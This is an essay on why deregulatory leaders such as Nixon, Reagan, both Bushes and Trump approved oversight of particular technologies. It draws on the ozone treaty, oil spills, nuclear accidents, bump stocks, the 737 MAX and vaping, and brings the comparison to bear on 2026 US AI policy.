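# When deregulatory leaders accepted oversight of a risky technology

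## What counts as a reversal, and which cases are compared

Several leaders who came to office opposed to regulating business, or uninterested in it, later approved strict rules for a particular dangerous product or technology. Richard Nixon signed the founding laws of modern American environmental regulation. Ronald Reagan backed a treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer and another that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. George W. Bush signed a far-reaching law on corporate accounting. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy are interested in these cases because the Trump administration opposed AI regulation when it took office in 2025 but by mid-2026 was asking companies for early access to their most capable models.

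Reagan's ozone decision is the clearest example of the puzzle. As the Republican candidate, he blamed the country's economic trouble partly on "needless regulation" and said that regulation, "like fire, makes a good servant but a bad master" (Reagan 1980, *Remarks at the International Business Council in Chicago*). Two days after taking office, he put Vice President George H. W. Bush in charge of cutting rules, partly to shrink the Federal Register, the daily publication in which US agencies print their regulations (Reagan 1981, *Remarks Announcing the Establishment of the Presidential Task Force on Regulatory Relief*). Then, in June 1987, Reagan told American negotiators to seek a worldwide freeze on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals sold for refrigerators, air conditioners and foam insulation, followed by a cut of half. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group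 that publishes declassified documents, he overruled members of his own Cabinet to do so. The treaty, the Montreal Protocol, followed in September, and every country has since ratified it.

Reagan's 1980 speech leaves some room for accepting regulation. He granted that no one could argue with the intent of rules for health, safety and clean air, but complained that they too often worked against people's interests. A president who objects to regulation on those grounds, rather than on principle, might accept a rule whose benefits plainly exceed its costs.

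### Terms and borderline cases

A deregulatory leader is a head of government whose stated programme or record favours fewer rules on business. Oversight is any arrangement that lets a public body inspect, limit or forbid what the makers of a technology do. It is binding if the law punishes companies that refuse it, and voluntary if it depends on their consent. A reversal occurs when a leader who opposed or ignored oversight of a technology later approves that oversight.

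Under these definitions, whether a law counts as a reversal depends on who signed it, not on how strict it is. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest overhaul of American banking rules in decades, is not a reversal because Barack Obama, who signed it, had wanted tighter rules all along.

Nixon qualifies only because the definition of a reversal includes the words "or ignoring". His environmental aide, Whitaker (1988), recalled in *Earth Day Recollections* that neither party's 1968 campaign gave the environment more than "lip service", and that Nixon made a single radio speech on it. The magazine Distillations quotes Nixon telling his adviser John Ehrlichman, "In a flat choice between smoke and jobs, we're for jobs", and asking Ehrlichman to keep him out of trouble on the environment. He was indifferent to the issue, with a lean towards industry. His wider record was not deregulatory either.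 Herbert Stein, who chaired Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote that the administration had probably imposed more new regulation than any since the New Deal, a remark that appears in the Miller Center's *Richard Nixon*. The Hoover Institution dates the federal agencies for workplace safety, consumer products and the environment to his presidency, along with wage and price controls. His case can show how a president who doesn't care about an issue comes to act on it, but it is weak evidence about what would move a president who objects to regulation as such.

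Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is borderline for a different reason, which is that it requires very little of anyone. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models, but they may also decline, as lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) point out. Even so, Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, call the order a notable shift for an administration that had been "nearly hands-off", and Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes the shift in stronger terms. In September the president added another order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and a safety pact with AI companies, which is also voluntary according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more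 data centers* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with the companies instead of regulating them.

The June order lets a public body inspect the models, so it creates oversight, and Trump's move counts as a reversal. But a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part, so the case should carry less weight than a treaty or a statute.

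### Kingdon's three streams

Much of the writing on sudden policy change uses terms from the American political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* tried to explain why governments take up some problems and leave others alone. Kingdon described three largely separate streams. The problem stream holds the issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream holds the proposals that specialists inside and outside government work out, and the political stream includes the public mood, elections and the positions of interest groups. Change becomes likely during a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called the people who spend time, energy and money joining the three during a window "policy entrepreneurs".

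This explanation depends mostly on the streams being separate. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, trace that idea to a 1972 model by Cohen, March and Olsen, who described organisations as "organized anarchies", short of time and unsure of their own preferences. Officials in such organisations often adopt a solution that someone prepared earlier, perhaps for another purpose, instead of designing one for the problem they face. If that is right, what a president signs after a shock depends heavily on which proposals were already available.

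The Option Space, a publication on AI and international affairs, has used the scheme to examine when "warning shots" lead to international agreements. In writing on AI, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable. The ozone case fits well. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, which made the problem vivid. The United Nations already had a negotiating framework, and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes for CFCs. In Washington, the industry had dropped its opposition, and Secretary of State George Shultz pressed for a treaty in the Cabinet. By contrast, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led to major reforms in American regulation but no treaty, because the harm crossed no border and other governments saw it as an American problem.

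The scheme has weaknesses as a theory. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge complaints that its users fail to define and measure its concepts consistently, and a 2016 review of more than 300 articles found that analysts used the same terms but defined them differently. Kingdon also built the scheme to explain agendas, and many proposals that reach the agenda are never adopted. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) treats that gap as one of its puzzles.

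Explanations based on policy windows can also be circular, because windows are far easier to identify after a law has passed. A historian who infers the window from the law has not explained why the law passed. The political stream is also too coarse a category for studying reversals, since "favourable politics" covers both a president who has come to believe the technology is dangerous and one who is no longer politically able to refuse oversight.

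### The cases

Eight episodes make up the comparison, two of them refusals.

| Leader | Technology or product | Earlier stance | What the leader approved | Year | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Nixon | Industrial and vehicle pollution | Indifferent | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA); Clean Air Act | 1970 | Binding |
| Ronald Reagan | CFCs and related chemicals | Campaigned against "needless regulation" | Montreal Protocol | 1987 | Binding |
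| Ronald Reagan | Ground-launched nuclear missiles of intermediate range | Opposed the SALT II arms treaty | Treaty with the Soviet Union abolishing them, with inspections | 1987 | Binding |
| George H. W. Bush | Sulphur dioxide from power stations (acid rain) | Led Reagan's task force on regulatory relief | Clean Air Act Amendments | 1990 | Binding |
| George W. Bush | Company accounts and audits | Favoured lighter regulation | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 2002 | Binding |
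| Donald Trump | Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) | "Nearly hands-off" | Early government access to models; safety pact with companies | 2026 | Voluntary |
| Ronald Reagan | Sulphur dioxide from power stations | Against new controls | No acid-rain law | 1981–1989 | None |
| George W. Bush | Carbon dioxide | Promised limits on power stations in 2000 | Nothing; dropped the promise and rejected the Kyoto Protocol | 2001 | None |

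Two of the approvals stretch the definitions. The makers of nuclear missiles are governments, and company accounts are not a technology in any ordinary sense. The missile approval is included because it documents how a hard-liner's credibility with a rival can matter, and the accounts approval because it documents the effect of fear for the markets, both better than any closer match does.

All five leaders are Republican presidents of the United States, so we can conclude little from them about a prime minister who controls a parliament. The episodes are also not independent. The elder Bush was Reagan's vice president, and the law he signed in 1990 also wrote ozone protection into domestic statute, according to the timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

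### Leaders who did not move

Scholars write books about the Montreal Protocol and diplomats celebrate its anniversaries, but few people commemorate a treaty that a president declined to negotiate. A list of famous examples will therefore contain mostly successful reversals, and whatever happened before them will look like a cause.

Judging whether company support moves presidents requires looking at refusals as well as reversals. If regulated companies had switched sides before eight of ten reversals, but also before eight of every ten refusals, the pattern would be very weak evidence that their support mattered. A list of reversals shows only how often companies had switched when the president moved. An adviser who wants to predict a president's behaviour needs to know how often presidents move when companies switch, which also requires counting the refusals that followed a switch.

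The Option Space partly avoids this bias toward successes. It picked cases that are well documented, discrete, often cited in AI governance debates and varied in how much cooperation followed. Requiring variety guards against the bias, but some of it remains because the cases also had to be often cited, and people tend to cite what succeeded.

There are too few episodes for a count to be meaningful, so paired comparisons are more useful. Reagan accepted limits on CFCs but resisted them on acid rain in the same decade, with the same philosophy and many of the same officials. His general view of regulation can't explain the difference, so something about the two problems must. George H. W. Bush then accepted the acid-rain controls that Reagan had refused. Comparing the two presidents holds the problem roughly constant, though the science and Congress had also changed by 1990. George W. Bush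 also treated two problems differently, signing an accounting law within eighteen months of abandoning his promise on carbon dioxide.

Refusals leave thinner records. Staff write an options paper when a president has to choose. When an issue is dropped two levels below the president, there may be no paper at all, and the historian has to guess whether anybody argued for oversight.

### Persuasion and pressure

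A president can sign a rule without changing their mind about it. They may sign because new evidence or argument has persuaded them that the danger justifies the rule. They may also sign under pressure, because refusing would do them more damage than agreeing, whether in votes, in Congress or in the markets, while their opinion of the rule stays the same. Once public attention fades, a persuaded president is likely to defend the rule, while one who signed under pressure is likely to underfund it or look for exemptions.

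Formal instructions are poor evidence of why a leader accepted limits. Reagan's June 1987 memo setting the American negotiating position gives no rationale for them, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's *Memo Review of President Reagan's memo to Domestic Policy Council Members, 06/25/1987* (2025). In the options paper behind the memo, staff of the Domestic Policy Council, the Cabinet body that handled the dispute, listed the agencies that favoured each choice, and Reagan initialled the options he wanted. For the second round of cuts he chose the automatic version, which only the State Department and the EPA supported. Six other agencies wanted the cuts to depend on a further vote, and three wanted no second round on the schedule at all. A president merely going along with his Cabinet would not have picked the automatic version. But the same paper also includes the argument that without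 a treaty, "Congress and the courts may require unilateral domestic reductions", and Reagan's initials do not show whether that argument persuaded him.

A candid diary is better evidence of a leader's earlier view than speeches are. On 18 June 1987 Reagan wrote of the ozone decision, "Right now I don't have the answers." He had initialled the paper by 24 June. The entry suggests he was undecided rather than hostile six days earlier, so his position changed less than one would expect from his speeches. The National Security Archive calls what happened in between "something of a mystery". Its explanations are Shultz's lobbying, a favourable cost-benefit analysis by the president's own economists, and the Iran-Contra scandal, which had weakened the administration's conservatives.

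Timing can help distinguish between such explanations. Whitaker cites White House polls in which the share of Americans who thought protecting the environment important rose from 1 percent in May 1969 to a quarter in May 1971. Nixon sent Congress his plan for the EPA in July 1970, while that share was rising, as one would expect if he was responding to public pressure. Whitaker thought the result would have been the same under Nixon's opponent, Hubert Humphrey. If he is right, Nixon's own opinions explain little, but Whitaker was a Nixon aide writing eighteen years later in the EPA's own journal, so he is not a disinterested judge. On ozone, Reagan's EPA administrator, Lee Thomas, told TIME that the president was supportive, especially once it was clear that business was too. It is therefore uncertain whether Reagan would have kept his position if industry had been united against it.

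Whether a president publicizes the decision also matters. The Reagan White House deliberately kept the June 1987 choice out of the news. A politician seeking votes would have announced it, so the secrecy is evidence against an electoral motive. The secrecy is consistent with Reagan having been persuaded, but also with his having given in and not wanting his conservative supporters to notice.

A leader's conduct after signing is probably the best test of a reversal, because the immediate pressure has usually eased by then. The EPA ordered domestic CFC cuts in August 1988, while Reagan was still president and before the treaty entered into force. Nixon, by contrast, vetoed the water-pollution law of 1972, largely over its cost to the federal budget, and Congress overrode him. Such evidence needs careful reading, because a president who sincerely wanted clean rivers might still object to the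 cost of the sewage plants. President George H. W. Bush accepted the expensive acid-rain controls in 1990 without changing his view of regulation in general, and in 1992 he was still calling it "a hidden tax on all Americans".

Trump's order of June 2026 is too recent to show much about later conduct, and the most useful evidence so far concerns its timing. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Trump had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures. He signed the narrower text twelve days later. If the reports are right, pressure from people who wanted less oversight shaped the final wording, but that does not explain why he signed an order at all.

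## How accidents change a sceptical leader's position

When a leader who dislikes regulation approves a strict rule, observers usually look for a recent disaster and often find one. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists mining and railway accidents, cholera epidemics, unsafe drugs and London's "killer fogs" among the events that prompted governments to regulate over two centuries. These examples show that rules often follow disasters, but they don't explain how a disaster leads a president to approve a rule they would have refused a month earlier.

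The process has five broad steps. First, a product or plant harms people. Second, investigators, officials or reporters settle on a cause. Third, press coverage and public worry increase. Fourth, someone with a proposal already drafted presents it to the leader. Fifth, attention fades, and opponents reopen debate on any parts of the result they dislike. A sceptical leader is most likely to be persuaded at the second step, on learning the cause, and pressured at the third, when public attention makes it harder to refuse.

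### From harm to rule

Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" but used it loosely, for anything from a disaster to a policy maker's personal experience. In *After Disaster*, a 1997 comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland defined a potential focusing event more strictly. It is sudden and relatively rare, it harms a definable place or group or reveals that such harm is possible, and policy makers and the public learn of it at almost the same moment. The last condition matters most for a sceptical leader. Officials normally hear of a problem before voters do and can quietly decide to leave it alone, but a sudden accident gives them no time to do this before the public finds out.

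Birkland used the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether an event will change anything. Most disasters get a burst of coverage, but many have no further effect. The outcome depends partly on who is ready to use the event. Earthquakes had a lobby of seismologists and engineers who wanted research money and better building standards, while hurricanes had no comparable group. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reviews later studies in the same tradition and reports that policy windows tend to open as experience of the same failure accumulates, rather than after a single event. On very divisive subjects, attention can even work against change, because both sides flood the debate with their own account of the problem. The review's example is school shootings, which dominate the news but seldom change the law.

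The same review finds that surprise can help officials, because they can blame chance instead of themselves if they can say that nobody could have foreseen an event. This probably helps a leader who has spent years opposing a rule, since they can now accept it without admitting that they were wrong. But an accident blamed on chance is also a weaker argument for regulation.

Congress had argued for years about liability for oil spills without passing a law when the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. After the spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and George H. W. Bush, who had run Reagan's task force on cutting rules, signed it. The deadlocked bills already contained most of a policy, so Bush didn't have to commission a new one.

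The much larger Gulf of Mexico spill of 2010 went differently. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* follows it almost month by month. Barack Obama was not a deregulator in general, but he was relaxed about offshore drilling. Weeks before the accident he announced an expansion and said that rigs "generally don't cause spills". The record seemed to support him, as offshore operations on federal leases had spilled about 121,000 barrels of oil in the 35 years to 2009. On 20 April the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing eleven workers, and the well released an estimated 4.9 million barrels.

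Attention to offshore drilling rose steeply and then fell almost as steeply. The *New York Times* and *Washington Post* together ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May. By August, a month after engineers capped the well, coverage was approaching its old level. Gallup polls followed the same pattern. In March 2010 Americans preferred energy production to environmental protection by 7 percentage points. In May they preferred environmental protection by 16, and by March 2011 they preferred energy production again, by 9. Congress held more hearings on offshore regulation in 2010 than in the previous twenty years combined, but its interest had also subsided by 2012.

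Within a month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service, the agency that leased the seabed, collected royalties and policed safety. Earlier proposals to reorganise the agency aimed to streamline it so that it would collect more of the money companies owed. None proposed splitting it for the sake of safety, so the administration had to improvise. Carrigan found that dividing the agency did little to change how its staff worked together.

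Carrigan partly defends such symbolic measures on the grounds that, if public alarm is going to pass, they keep the government from locking in rules that people will not want a year later. This defence depends on calm opinion being the better guide to risk, which is doubtful for rare disasters. Americans were calm in early 2010 partly because so little oil had spilled for a generation. If a leader waits for opinion to settle, the public may go back to underestimating the risk.

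### The comparison in *Policy Shock*

The most systematic comparison of this kind is *Policy Shock* (2017), a book edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University. It opens with essays on the economics, psychology and politics of risk, followed by ten historical case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan on offshore oil (from the Santa Barbara spill of 1969 onwards), nuclear power and financial crashes.

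The editors' central finding is that crises lead to different kinds of regulation, and that severity is only one reason. According to Wiener's *Recalibrating Risk* (2014), governments may dismiss officials, require more disclosure, leave the matter to insurers, tighten standards, raise penalties, reorganise agencies, fund research or use economic incentives. A deregulatory leader who has to act can therefore choose among measures that cost companies very different amounts. Appointing new officials and adding reporting duties, for example, look like action but constrain nobody very tightly.

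In Balleisen's account, an accident is more likely to bring significant rather than cosmetic change if the government had already put a lot of work into reforms that opponents had blocked. Visible victims and villains, a persuasive story about what went wrong, and a run of similar events also help. So does "proximity", which includes both distance and how closely the technology and institutions that failed seem to resemble people's own. He also warns that the process often takes a decade or more, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use the brief period of public attention.

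In *Recalibrating risk*, the book's closing chapter, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) state that they chose cases in which regulation typically did follow the crisis, because they wanted to know how it happened. They name shocks that led to little regulation, among them American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, and note that the acid-rain programme of 1990 needed no crisis. The book can therefore show what sort of rule tends to follow an oil spill, but not how likely a given spill is to lead to any rule.

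### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power comes closest to a repeated experiment, since three serious accidents happened in one industry over 32 years.

On 28 March 1979 a cooling fault, made worse by mechanical failures and operators' errors, melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The accident happened twelve days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant. President Carter appointed a commission, and its report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change operator training, emergency planning and control room design. Nuclear power companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, later that year. American regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. The accident is often given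 as a main reason for that gap, but utilities had begun cancelling orders before it, as demand for electricity slowed and borrowing costs rose.

The accident had no general effect on how many reactors governments and utilities started building across 31 countries between 1965 and 2009. Chernobyl did, though its effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years.

Chernobyl's reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material from Ukraine to Scandinavia. Soviet leaders said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months governments had agreed two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on assistance. Operators also created a worldwide association, which copied the peer inspections that American companies had adopted after Three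 Mile Island. But the conventions covered what a government must do after an accident and left the design and running of reactors to each country.

In West Germany, support for the country's nuclear programme fell from 52 percent in 1982 to 29 percent shortly after the Chernobyl explosion, according to Renn, and the government created an environment ministry within weeks. It is hard to say how much the accident contributed to Germany's later rejection of nuclear power. Karena Kalmbach, who studies European reactions to Chernobyl, doubted its importance in an interview published by Clean Energy Wire as *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood a chance even without Chernobyl* (2016).

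Fukushima produced the clearest reversal of the three, in Germany, 9,000 kilometres from the accident. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed about 20,000 people in Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, had extended the working lives of German reactors the previous autumn. Three days after the tsunami she suspended the extension, and that summer parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022. Merkel explained that she had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she had not expected such an accident in a technically advanced country like Japan. Her reversal is an almost pure example of Balleisen's proximity, because an accident at a Japanese reactor was harder to dismiss than one at a Soviet reactor had been.

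Merkel also faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg sixteen days after the tsunami, and her party lost power there to a coalition led by the Greens. The timing fits both her explanation and the electoral one. Her decision largely restored a nuclear phase-out that a Social Democratic and Green government had legislated in 2002.

Other governments did much less after Fukushima. French and American policy makers stressed how their own plants differed from the Japanese ones, and less than a year after the meltdowns, American regulators approved their first new reactors since Three Mile Island. The IAEA's members adopted a non-binding action plan. Japan replaced its regulator, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) describes a similar response to the financial crisis and the Gulf oil spill, after which governments reorganised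 regulators to sharpen their focus.

### Five conditions, and too few cases

The review of warning shots that matched the ozone treaty to Kingdon's streams was written with AI incidents in mind, and also covers the nuclear accidents and Covid-19. It concludes that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions already hold: a competent institution can convene governments, nobody can reasonably dispute the cause, the harm crosses borders, governments' political interests line up, and a workable solution is available.

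Chernobyl met all five conditions. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, which employed both nuclear engineers and people who could draft a treaty, and the source of the fallout was clear. Three Mile Island did not meet the condition of cross-border harm. Covid-19 lacked both political alignment and clear attribution, since governments still argue over whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. The resulting pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

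Four of the conditions carry over fairly easily to a single leader deciding on a domestic rule. Cross-border harm matters less for a domestic rule, though something like Balleisen's proximity may take its place.

The review's evidence for its five conditions is weak, however. Each condition can be present or absent, so they can combine in 32 ways, and the review has only four main cases. An analyst could therefore nearly always find a set of conditions that separates the successes from the failures. "Political alignment" is also as circular as Kingdon's windows can be, since the best evidence of it is that governments agreed. Fukushima shows how hard it is to identify which conditions matter. It had a clear cause and a well-established agency, yet it led to no new treaty. This may be because it did no serious harm abroad, or because the 1986 conventions already covered the obvious gap, and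 it is impossible to tell from this case which explanation is right. The review calls its conditions "a rough map" and says they can't be used to make predictions.

Evidence that disasters bring reform is weaker in larger samples. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, examined 85 countries over eight years, including countries where policy did not change. They compared the number of natural disasters, and the deaths, losses and people affected, with changes in each country's policy for reducing disaster risk. After allowing for income, type of hazard and each country's initial policies, they found generally no association.

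The result can't be applied directly to technology. An earthquake has no manufacturer to regulate, and eight years may be too short to see reforms if Balleisen is right that they take a decade. But given the study, we can't presume that a big enough shock will bring about reform.

### Three shocks under one president

Donald Trump's first term allows a narrower comparison because the leader stays the same. In January 2017 Trump ordered agencies to identify two regulations for removal for each new one they issued. Over the next three years he nevertheless announced three federal restrictions on products after people had died: a ban on a gun accessory, the grounding of an airliner and a ban on flavoured e-cigarettes. He acted in all three cases, so they share the bias of *Policy Shock*, but they are still useful for seeing what happens after the announcement.

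On 1 October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas fired more than a thousand rounds into a concert crowd and killed 60 people, including two who died of their injuries years later. He used bump stocks, attachments that harness a semi-automatic rifle's recoil so that it fires almost as fast as a machine gun. The shooting was a crime rather than an accident, and the devices worked as intended, so the cause was clear from the start. Within days the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-owners' lobby, called on the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to review whether bump stocks were legal. This made a new law look less necessary, even though the bureau had already concluded more than ten times that federal law did not cover the devices.

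The Justice Department asked for public comments in December 2017 and might have gone no further. In February 2018 another gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. He did not use a bump stock, but six days later Trump told the department to propose a ban on the devices. At a televised meeting with members of Congress, Trump also supported wider background checks and a higher minimum age for buying rifles. NRA officials met him the following evening, and by mid-March the White House had stopped pressing for the age limit. It kept the bump stock ban, which the NRA had already said it could accept.

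The department's rule reclassified bump stocks as machine guns and took effect in March 2019. Owners had to destroy them or hand them in. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a statute, had warned that a regulation would not hold up in court. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court struck the rule down 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a rifle with a bump stock still fires only one shot for each function of the trigger, so it falls outside the statutory definition. Justice Samuel Alito added that Congress could amend the law, but it did not do so that year. Trump's campaign said people should respect the decision. Bans in more than a dozen states remained in force.

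Trump could have asked Congress for a bump-stock law in early 2018, when several Republicans said they would support one. He chose a regulation instead, which spared his party a vote on guns and made the ban depend on a reading of the statute that the government had rejected for a decade.

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after a repeated failure, as DeLeo and colleagues would predict. An Indonesian Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued instructions to pilots and let the model keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing 157 more. In both aircraft, software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

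Trump heard mostly from people who wanted to keep the MAX flying. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called him on 12 March to say it was safe, and the FAA said that evening that it had no basis for a grounding. Trump himself had complained on Twitter that day that aeroplanes were becoming too complex to fly. By then China and the European Union had grounded the MAX. Canada joined them on the morning of 13 March, citing satellite data that showed similar flight paths in the two crashes. Trump spoke to Muilenburg, the transport secretary and the acting head of the FAA, and announced the American grounding himself that afternoon. Boeing then said it supported the decision.

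The effects of evidence and pressure are hard to separate here, since the satellite data arrived just as the United States was becoming the last major country to let the plane fly. The decision was also easier because the FAA already had the power to ground aircraft, and a grounding ends once the maker fixes the fault. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020.

Congress took longer to change how the FAA certifies aircraft. For decades the agency had let manufacturers' own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and a law that Trump signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash had extended the practice. In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the Democratic majority on the House transport committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. That December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability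 Act, which requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act for it, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems, and penalises supervisors who put improper pressure on those employees.

Trump's signature on this law is weak evidence of his views. Congress had attached it to a huge spending and pandemic-relief bill, which he held up for several days because he wanted larger payments to households. His objections did not concern aircraft. Most of the law has lasted, with some weakening. In December 2022 Congress exempted two later MAX models from its deadline for modern cockpit alerts, in return for other safety changes. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some individual aircraft, a task it had taken from the company after the crashes.

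In the case of vaping, officials aimed the rule at the wrong cause. In the summer of 2019 doctors across the United States began reporting severe lung injuries among people who vaped. By 11 September they had reported more than 450 possible cases and six deaths. That day Trump announced in the Oval Office that the government would take flavoured e-cigarettes off the market. With him were Melania Trump, health secretary Alex Azar and Ned Sharpless, the acting head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Melania Trump had raised the issue publicly two days earlier, and the president mentioned her concern as the mother of a teenager. Azar presented new survey figures showing that more than a quarter of high-school students were using e-cigarettes.

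Teenage nicotine use was a real problem, and flavours probably contributed to it, but they were not causing the lung injuries. In November government scientists found vitamin E acetate, an oily additive, in lung fluid from all 29 patients they tested. Sellers were using it mainly to dilute illicit cannabis products. The final count was 68 deaths and more than 2,800 people in hospital, and the announced ban would have protected very few of them. As the cause became clearer, the outbreak no longer provided an urgent reason for the ban.

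Meanwhile, vape-shop owners and customers who opposed the plan rallied outside the White House under the slogan "We Vape, We Vote", and an industry association circulated polling from states that Trump needed to win in 2020. His campaign manager reportedly warned him about the electoral cost, and in early November he declined to approve the plan his officials had prepared. Later that month he had tobacco and vaping executives debate children's health groups in front of him.

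The FDA's January 2020 policy covered only flavoured cartridges for pod devices such as Juul's. It exempted menthol, disposable devices, and the refillable tanks that vape shops sell. Teenagers moved to the exempt products. Among high-school students who vaped, the share using disposables rose from 2.4 percent in 2019 to 26.5 percent in 2020.

Since 2016 every e-cigarette had needed FDA authorisation, and nearly all were on sale only because the agency had chosen not to enforce the requirement. Trump could therefore announce a ban, and then easily shrink it, without Congress or a new rule. The restrictions that lasted came from statutes. In December 2019 he signed a law raising the age for buying tobacco products to 21. The authorisation requirement also stayed in force, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sided with the FDA over its refusal to authorise flavoured liquids. Trump reportedly told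 Azar in January 2020 that he regretted getting involved. While campaigning in September 2024, he claimed to have saved flavoured vaping in 2019 and promised to save it again.

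## Competition for credit: Nixon and the environmental laws of 1969–1972

Electoral pressure helped to shrink Trump's vaping ban, but fifty years earlier it pushed Richard Nixon towards regulation. Nixon had told John Ehrlichman that in a choice between smoke and jobs he was for jobs. Yet in 1970 he signed the National Environmental Policy Act, set up the EPA and signed a Clean Air Act that gave carmakers about five years to remove 90 percent of the main pollutants from their exhaust. There is little sign that he had come to care more about pollution, but many more voters had, and his likeliest opponent in 1972 was the senator most closely associated with the issue.

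### Santa Barbara, the Cuyahoga and the polls

On 28 January 1969, eight days after Nixon took office, a Union Oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California. *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution* (Layzer and Rinfret, 2019) puts the leak at 20,000 gallons a day, but Distillations puts it at 210,000. Television stations across the country showed the fouled beaches and dying birds. Nixon walked along the sand in March and promised to do better than earlier governments, but his administration refused to cancel the drilling leases. Later that year the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, thick with oil and industrial chemicals, caught fire. It had burned several times before without attracting much national attention.

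Both were focusing events in Birkland's sense, but opinion had begun to shift well before them. The share of Americans who told pollsters that air pollution was a serious problem where they lived rose from 28 percent in 1965 to 55 percent in 1968 and 69 percent in 1970. For water pollution, the share rose from 35 percent to 58 percent and then 74 percent over the same years. Most of the increase in both came before the blowout.

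People then began to rank pollution among the country's main problems. The share Whitaker cites rose from 1 percent to a quarter in two years, putting pollution ahead of race, crime and poverty. Pollution had not suddenly become worse, and Layzer and Rinfret point out that some kinds were declining in the late 1960s because cities had banned rubbish burning and households had stopped heating with coal.

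Nixon could not easily ignore the popular issue of pollution because his chief rival, Edmund Muskie, was working on it. Muskie, a Democrat from Maine, had chaired the Senate's subcommittee on air and water pollution since 1963. Lyndon Johnson, when he was the Senate's majority leader, had put Muskie on the parent committee as a punishment for independence, and Muskie had asked why a man from Maine should care about air. By 1970 his nickname was "Mr. Clean". He had run for vice president in 1968 on the ticket that Nixon narrowly beat, and he became the favourite for the 1972 Democratic nomination after Senator Edward Kennedy drove off a bridge at Chappaquiddick in July 1969 and his passenger died.

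### The first bids

Senator Henry Jackson, another Democrat interested in the environment, introduced the bill for the National Environmental Policy Act three weeks after the Santa Barbara blowout. Muskie insisted on widening it. The final version required a detailed report on the environmental effects of any large project that needed federal money or a federal permit. The Senate passed its version unanimously and the House passed its own 372 to 15. Nixon opposed the bill at first, then signed it on 1 January 1970 and proclaimed the decade of the environment. According to Distillations, nobody in the White House foresaw what the reports would lead to. Environmental groups went to court to enforce the requirement and held up nuclear plants, offshore drilling and the Alaskan oil pipeline.

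Nixon then tried to take over the issue. He gave it a large part of his State of the Union address in January, and on 10 February he sent Congress a 37-point programme of 23 bills and 14 administrative actions. The CBS reporter Dan Rather joked that the president had caught the Democrats bathing and walked off with their clothes. On 22 April about 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day, a national day of rallies and teach-ins. Congress went into recess so its members could give speeches. Nixon kept quiet, since the organisers were hostile to him and had already turned down a meeting with Ehrlichman.

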